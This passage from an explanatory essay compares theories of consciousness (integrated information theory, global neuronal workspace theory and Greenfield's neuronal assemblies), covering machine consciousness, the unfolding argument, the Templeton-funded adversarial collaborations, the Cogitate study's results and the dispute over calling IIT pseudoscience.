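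Koch thinks a machine could be conscious without being alive. A neuromorphic computer, whose circuits physically imitate the connections of a brain, could in his view be as conscious as a person. Intel's Loihi 2 chip is an early prototype of such hardware, but he thinks a machine with even a fruit fly's consciousness is a long way off. He and Tononi wrote in 2017 that a highly conscious machine of this kind would have rights, including a right to its own life. The blog post *If you're reading this, you're conscious of reading* (2017) quotes the passage.

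Koch writes that chatbots feel nothing, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel seems at first to read IIT quite differently. In *AI & Consciousness* (2025), he describes it as potentially very liberal about machines, implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could easily build systems with as much consciousness as they liked. He repeats the point about engineers in a 2026 draft, *AI and Consciousness*.

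Most of this difference disappears once we specify which system is supposed to be conscious. According to IIT, small groups of transistors in a data centre may each have a trace of experience, but none of it would belong to the chatbot or have anything to do with the conversation. Schwitzgebel's second point is more awkward for the theory. Phi depends on wiring rather than intelligence, so a simple grid of connected parts that does nothing useful could be highly conscious. Koch and Tononi accept this, but many people would take it as a reason to doubt the theory's postulates.

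### Greenfield on machines

Greenfield (2012) took up the subject in *The singularity*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He had written about the singularity, a point at which machines design ever more intelligent machines and progress becomes explosive. He asked whether this will happen, how people should handle it, and how they could fit into the world that follows, perhaps by uploading their minds. Greenfield gave her "personal scientific take" on these three questions, which she presented as "reality checks" from neuroscience. She was the only neuroscientist among the contributors Chalmers listed.

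Greenfield's theory of assemblies can support two conclusions about machines. If consciousness depends only on how many units become active together and for how long, the theory does not rule out a conscious chip, since activity can spread through silicon as well as through tissue. But her account of how assemblies form relies on the brain's chemistry and on feedback from the body. If these are essential, an ordinary computer could not be conscious, and neither could Koch's neuromorphic machine unless it reproduced the chemistry too.

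This is an inference from her work on assemblies, not a summary of her reply to Chalmers. The second conclusion fits the details of her theory better, but diffusing chemicals may just be how brains produce large assemblies, and a machine might produce them in some other way. To show that biology is essential, she would have to explain what the chemistry contributes to experience apart from its effect on an assembly's size and duration.

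### The unfolding argument

A well-known objection to IIT begins with a mathematical fact that Tononi and Koch accept. If a task takes a limited number of steps, any network with loops, where signals can return to the units that sent them, can be replaced by a feed-forward network, where signals travel in only one direction. The replacement gives practically the same outputs for the same inputs but usually needs many more units.

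For example, in the two-unit circuit where each unit copies the other, the units swap states at every step, so after three steps each holds the other's original state. This loop can be "unfolded" into a chain of four pairs of units, with each pair after the first taking its states crosswise from the pair before. If the first pair is given the circuit's starting state, the fourth pair will show the same result as the circuit. The original circuit has phi above zero, while the chain has none, because no signal returns to an earlier unit.

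A large enough feed-forward machine could match a person's behaviour over any limited period, including everything the person said about being in pain or seeing red. According to IIT, the person would be conscious and the machine would not. But scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with what people report, and the person's and the machine's reports would be identical. Critics conclude that IIT is either false or impossible to test.

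Tononi and Koch accept that such a machine is possible and call it a perfect zombie. They reply that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in people and animals, which evolved with similar brains, but not in machines with a very different design, whose internal workings have to be examined. They propose to test IIT on healthy adults first, for instance by checking whether phi collapses under anaesthesia, and to extend it to machines only if it succeeds there.

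The reply is reasonable, since scientists often apply a well-tested theory to cases they cannot check directly. But all human brains have many other features besides loops. Success in humans would show that phi goes along with consciousness in brains like ours, but not that a machine would need phi rather than something that accompanies it.

The objection to IIT also applies to any other theory that makes consciousness depend on how a system works inside rather than on what it does, including Greenfield's. A feed-forward machine that behaved exactly like a person would not need to contain anything like a neuronal assembly.

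Erik Hoel, who helped develop IIT as Tononi's doctoral student, has used related reasoning to argue against the consciousness of chatbots. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, he seeks a proof that doesn't depend on choosing among the hundreds of existing theories. He requires only that a theory of consciousness be falsifiable and non-trivial. He argues that today's language models are so close to much simpler systems with the same inputs and outputs that no theory meeting both conditions could count them as conscious. Theories that link consciousness to continual learning do meet both conditions for humans, but current language models do not learn continually.

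Hoel and Koch therefore agree about today's chatbots but would disagree about some future ones. Hoel's argument would not apply to a language model that kept learning from its conversations. For Koch, that learning would make no difference as long as the model ran on ordinary chips.

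## Did the debate lead to the later experiments that test rival theories?

The debate probably did not lead to these experiments. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation began a programme of experiments in which supporters of rival theories of consciousness agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. No known account of the programme's origin mentions Koch's debates with Greenfield, and none of its studies tests her theory. The only visible link is Koch, who hosted the workshop that led to the first study.

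### How the programme began

Dawid Potgieter, the foundation officer in charge of the programme, traced the idea to a 2017 event of the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that promotes transparent research. He designed and launched the programme in 2018, as he recalls in *Accelerating Research on Consciousness: The Structured Adversarial Collaboration Process*. He told BBC Science Focus that he would consider it successful "if we kill off one theory". He did not expect a single theory to explain everything, according to Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019).

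The Templeton World Charity Foundation committed $30 million and supported workshops where theorists looked for experiments that would distinguish between their theories. The first took place at the Allen Institute in March 2018, according to the foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*. Koch's guests included Tononi, Chalmers and Stanislas Dehaene, the leading proponent of GNWT. The foundation funded the resulting proposal in May 2019. Koch hosted another workshop that October, on testing IIT and GNWT in animals.

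Koch clearly helped to start the experiments, but there is no evidence that arguing with Greenfield gave him the idea. Nearly ten years had passed since the London debate, and in that time he had changed theories. His main opponent was now Dehaene. The philanthropist John Templeton founded both the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the London debate, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, but that doesn't show that the debate influenced the programme.

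### Stage debates and adversarial collaborations

In a stage debate, each speaker chooses which evidence to present, and good speakers have an advantage. Koch could describe the cell that responded to Halle Berry and Greenfield could describe her films of brain slices, but neither had to name a result that would prove them wrong.

An adversarial collaboration removes much of this freedom. The two camps look for an experiment in which their theories predict different results. They record what each theory predicts and which results would count as failures, and other researchers then run the experiment. In the first study, six laboratories with no stake in either theory followed a shared protocol, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Virginia Cooper, an adviser at the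 Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024), sees another benefit in scientists having to understand the opposing theory as well as their own.

The method has weak points. Theorists still choose which predictions to test, and a prediction about brain anatomy can fail without refuting the idea behind the theory. The separation between theorists and data was also less strict than it sounds. ARC-COGITATE, the website of the group that ran the first study, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, one of three that recorded from electrodes inside patients' brains. This is a minor flaw and not a reason to distrust the results, because other researchers collected and analysed the data and the results did not especially favour IIT.

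### Global neuronal workspace theory

According to GNWT, many specialised systems in the brain process information unconsciously at the same time. A network of neurons with long fibres, spread across the prefrontal and parietal cortex, selects one piece, amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Other systems can then use it, including those that let a person talk about it. The theory identifies consciousness with this global availability.

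The broadcast begins abruptly, an event known in the theory as ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) discusses the attentional blink, which provides some of the best evidence for this abrupt start. When two targets follow each other quickly in a stream of images, people often miss the second. They tend to see it fully or not at all.

This is awkward for Greenfield, because if awareness grows with the size of an assembly, we would expect glimpses to range from dim to bright. She could reply that her theory is about how conscious a person is overall, but she also uses assemblies to explain how someone comes to see a particular thing, such as their grandmother walking into the room.

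### The first study

The Cogitate Consortium published its results in *Nature* in April 2025. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, studied 256 people with three recording methods:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), with 120 people, tracks blood flow. It shows where activity occurs but blurs its timing.
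- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), with 102 people, picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Its timing is precise, but signals from neighbouring regions can mix.
- Intracranial electrodes, in 34 patients with epilepsy, are precise in both time and place but cover only parts of the brain.

The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and false fonts, which are invented characters that resemble letters. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants had to spot two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters and false fonts didn't matter for the task, so the brain's response to them was more likely to reflect seeing them than deciding what to do about them.

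The researchers wanted to know which brain regions carry information about what a person sees, and for how long. All the pictures were easy to see, so the study did not compare seeing with failing to see.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | At the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal activity should not help to identify it | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned; adding prefrontal activity did not help |
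| What happens while the experience lasts? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active; the prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but did not ignite when it disappeared |
| Which regions synchronise? | Regions that recognise faces or objects stay in step with early visual areas | Those regions fall briefly into step with the prefrontal cortex | The measure agreed in advance supported neither |

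To find out what information a region carries, the researchers trained software to identify the picture from the activity there. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, the software told faces from objects more than 95% of the time. With prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70% accurate, where chance would give 50%. For the direction of a face, accuracy was about 95% at the back, but the prefrontal electrodes gave no usable information. MEG recordings from the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy, slightly above the 33% expected by chance, but the signal may have leaked from the back.

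The most serious result for GNWT was the lack of a response when a picture disappeared. When a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

IIT did better on duration, but only in part. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still in view.

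The lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain counted more directly against IIT. The researchers found only brief, early synchrony at low frequencies, most of it part of the immediate response to the picture. Using an exploratory measure based on the strength of the signals instead of their rhythm, they did find the link to the prefrontal cortex when GNWT predicted it, but only brief links with early visual areas. Only 12 electrodes were in those areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so IIT's supporters can reasonably ask for a better test.

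Counting successes alone would misleadingly favour IIT, because many theories predict that the back of the cortex carries visual content, and several could account for activity that lasts as long as the experience. IIT's prediction about synchrony was more distinctive, and it failed. The results also fit poorly with Koch's 2007 model, in which every coalition joined the front of the cortex to the back.

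### How the two camps responded

Both camps wrote interpretations of the results for the paper's supplement, and neither abandoned its theory. GNWT's proponents have also published their own interpretation of the data, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note. Koch was still applying IIT to chatbots in 2025.

GNWT's supporters can argue that the theory never depended on the prefrontal cortex alone. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), which grew out of a public debate in 2022, Dehaene calls it a common error to equate the workspace with prefrontal areas. This helps only a little, because he also says that the prefrontal cortex should represent any conscious content, even fine visual detail, if the person is attending to it. Attention is the better defence. The participants never needed to notice which way a face was turned, so perhaps many did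 not. This defence is weaker for a face vanishing, which is hard to miss.

IIT's supporters have a different defense. The same paper describes the physical basis of consciousness, under IIT, as units in a state of causal readiness, "regardless of activity". If silent neurons can contribute to experience, it is not obvious why experience should require lasting synchrony. But Tononi, Boly and Koch helped settle the predictions before the results came in, so they cannot fairly treat the synchrony prediction as irrelevant now.

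Ferrante and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They tested each theory's claims about the brain because its mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly, and they acknowledged that theorists could revise the anatomical claims and keep the core. They did not measure phi.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium presented the final results of its first study in June 2023 at a conference in New York. The foundation promoted them under the title *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness*. On 15 September, 124 scholars posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They thought the theory had little scientific support and received too much attention, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. Media coverage of the June results apparently prompted the letter, ScienceAlert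 reported.

Chalmers, who had helped design the study, agreed that IIT has many problems, but he compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Hoel had just published a book partly about IIT's failures, but he defended the theory in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* because he did not think a panel of experts should settle such questions by declaration. The Conversation pointed out that both sides were worried about the field's reputation. The signatories thought that association with IIT would damage it, while their critics were more worried about an accusation they considered unsupported.

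The label "pseudoscience" was too strong. IIT's supporters had named results that would count against the theory, which pseudosciences rarely do, and one of those results occurred. The letter's critics have a weaker case if IIT's supporters respond to each failure by changing only the theory's claims about anatomy, but then the same complaint would apply to GNWT.

Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, reassessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the quarrel. By late 2026 the criticism had spread well beyond IIT. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who had both signed the letter, argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories in general had not proved useful. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, summarised their argument that the theories are so flexible that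 supporters can explain away almost any negative result.

Goodale and Owen prefer experiments like one that Owen's team did with a patient in a vegetative state, who was awake but showed no outward sign of awareness. When the team asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded as a healthy volunteer's would. No grand theory had predicted this. The example shows that the field can make progress without such theories, but it can't be used to judge whether a patient, an animal or a machine that cannot follow the instruction is conscious.

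Other researchers blame the experiments or their assumptions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that different theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so a failed prediction counts against a whole class of theories rather than any single one. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, both members of the Cogitate Consortium, question whether waking experience is a continuous stream. If it is patchier than people think, researchers may be wrong to look for brain activity that lasts exactly as long as a picture is shown.

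### What the other studies test

The foundation has funded four more adversarial collaborations. One compares theories in which a perception can be conscious by itself with higher-order theories, in which the brain must also represent its own state. Another compares several higher-order theories with each other. A workshop on IIT and orchestrated objective reduction, the quantum theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, did not produce a suitable experiment.

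The two remaining studies involve IIT. Cyriel Pennartz of the University of Amsterdam leads one with Tononi and Karl Friston, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) and Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness*. It compares IIT with two theories, Friston's active inference and Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism. Both are versions of predictive processing, the view that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals.

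The other study tests IIT against GNWT in monkeys and mice. Koch co-wrote its protocol, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). The study's main advantage, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing GNW and IIT Through Animal Models*, is that the researchers can manipulate brain networks as well as record from them. The Cogitate Consortium is also running a second large study, according to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*.

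Greenfield did not take part in any of the foundation's six workshops. Her theory was not discussed at them, and it was not one of the five theories in the 2022 debate. In that debate, Dehaene used the phrase "distributed assembly of neurons" to mean a particular set of cells that encodes what a person is conscious of, which is closer to Koch's coalitions than to Greenfield's assemblies.

The foundation has given no known reason for leaving Greenfield out. The Cogitate researchers chose IIT and GNWT because both are prominent in the scientific literature, and her theory is much less prominent. Another practical obstacle is that researchers cannot use the dyes she uses to film neuronal assemblies in people.

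### A fair test of assemblies against IIT

The Cogitate data, which are now public, cannot test Greenfield's main claim because the participants were awake and saw every picture clearly, so their degree of consciousness hardly varied. However, only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as a face was in view. Greenfield would therefore need to say whether one assembly persists while a person sees a face steadily for a second and a half, or whether new ones keep replacing it.

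Before any test, Greenfield would have to define the size of an assembly in a way that another laboratory could measure, such as the number of neurons firing or the area of tissue where the voltage changes. She would also have to say when to measure it and what to expect when size and duration change in opposite directions, as they did in her anaesthetised rats. IIT's supporters would need to agree on a substitute for phi, since nobody can calculate phi for a brain. The obvious candidate is the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse.

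Both camps would then need a measure of consciousness that does not depend on either theory. Researchers could vary the depth of people's sleep or sedation, wake them repeatedly and ask what they had just been experiencing. Checking only whether people respond would not be enough, because dreamers are conscious without responding. Asking them after they wake could still miss experiences they had forgotten.

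The most useful cases are those where activity spreads widely but uniformly, because Greenfield's theory predicts a high degree of consciousness in them and IIT predicts little. To compare the theories fairly, researchers would have to vary the complexity of the response while keeping its size and duration constant, then vary those while keeping its complexity constant. Electrodes like those in the Cogitate study could help, but they sample too little of the brain to measure a whole assembly.

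Researchers could test the disagreement about silent neurons more directly in animals, by preventing nearly silent cells from firing. They would have to train the animals to signal what they see, and show that the intervention had not simply disrupted the signalling. The result would count against Greenfield's theory if perception changed while the assembly stayed the same, and against IIT if perception did not change.
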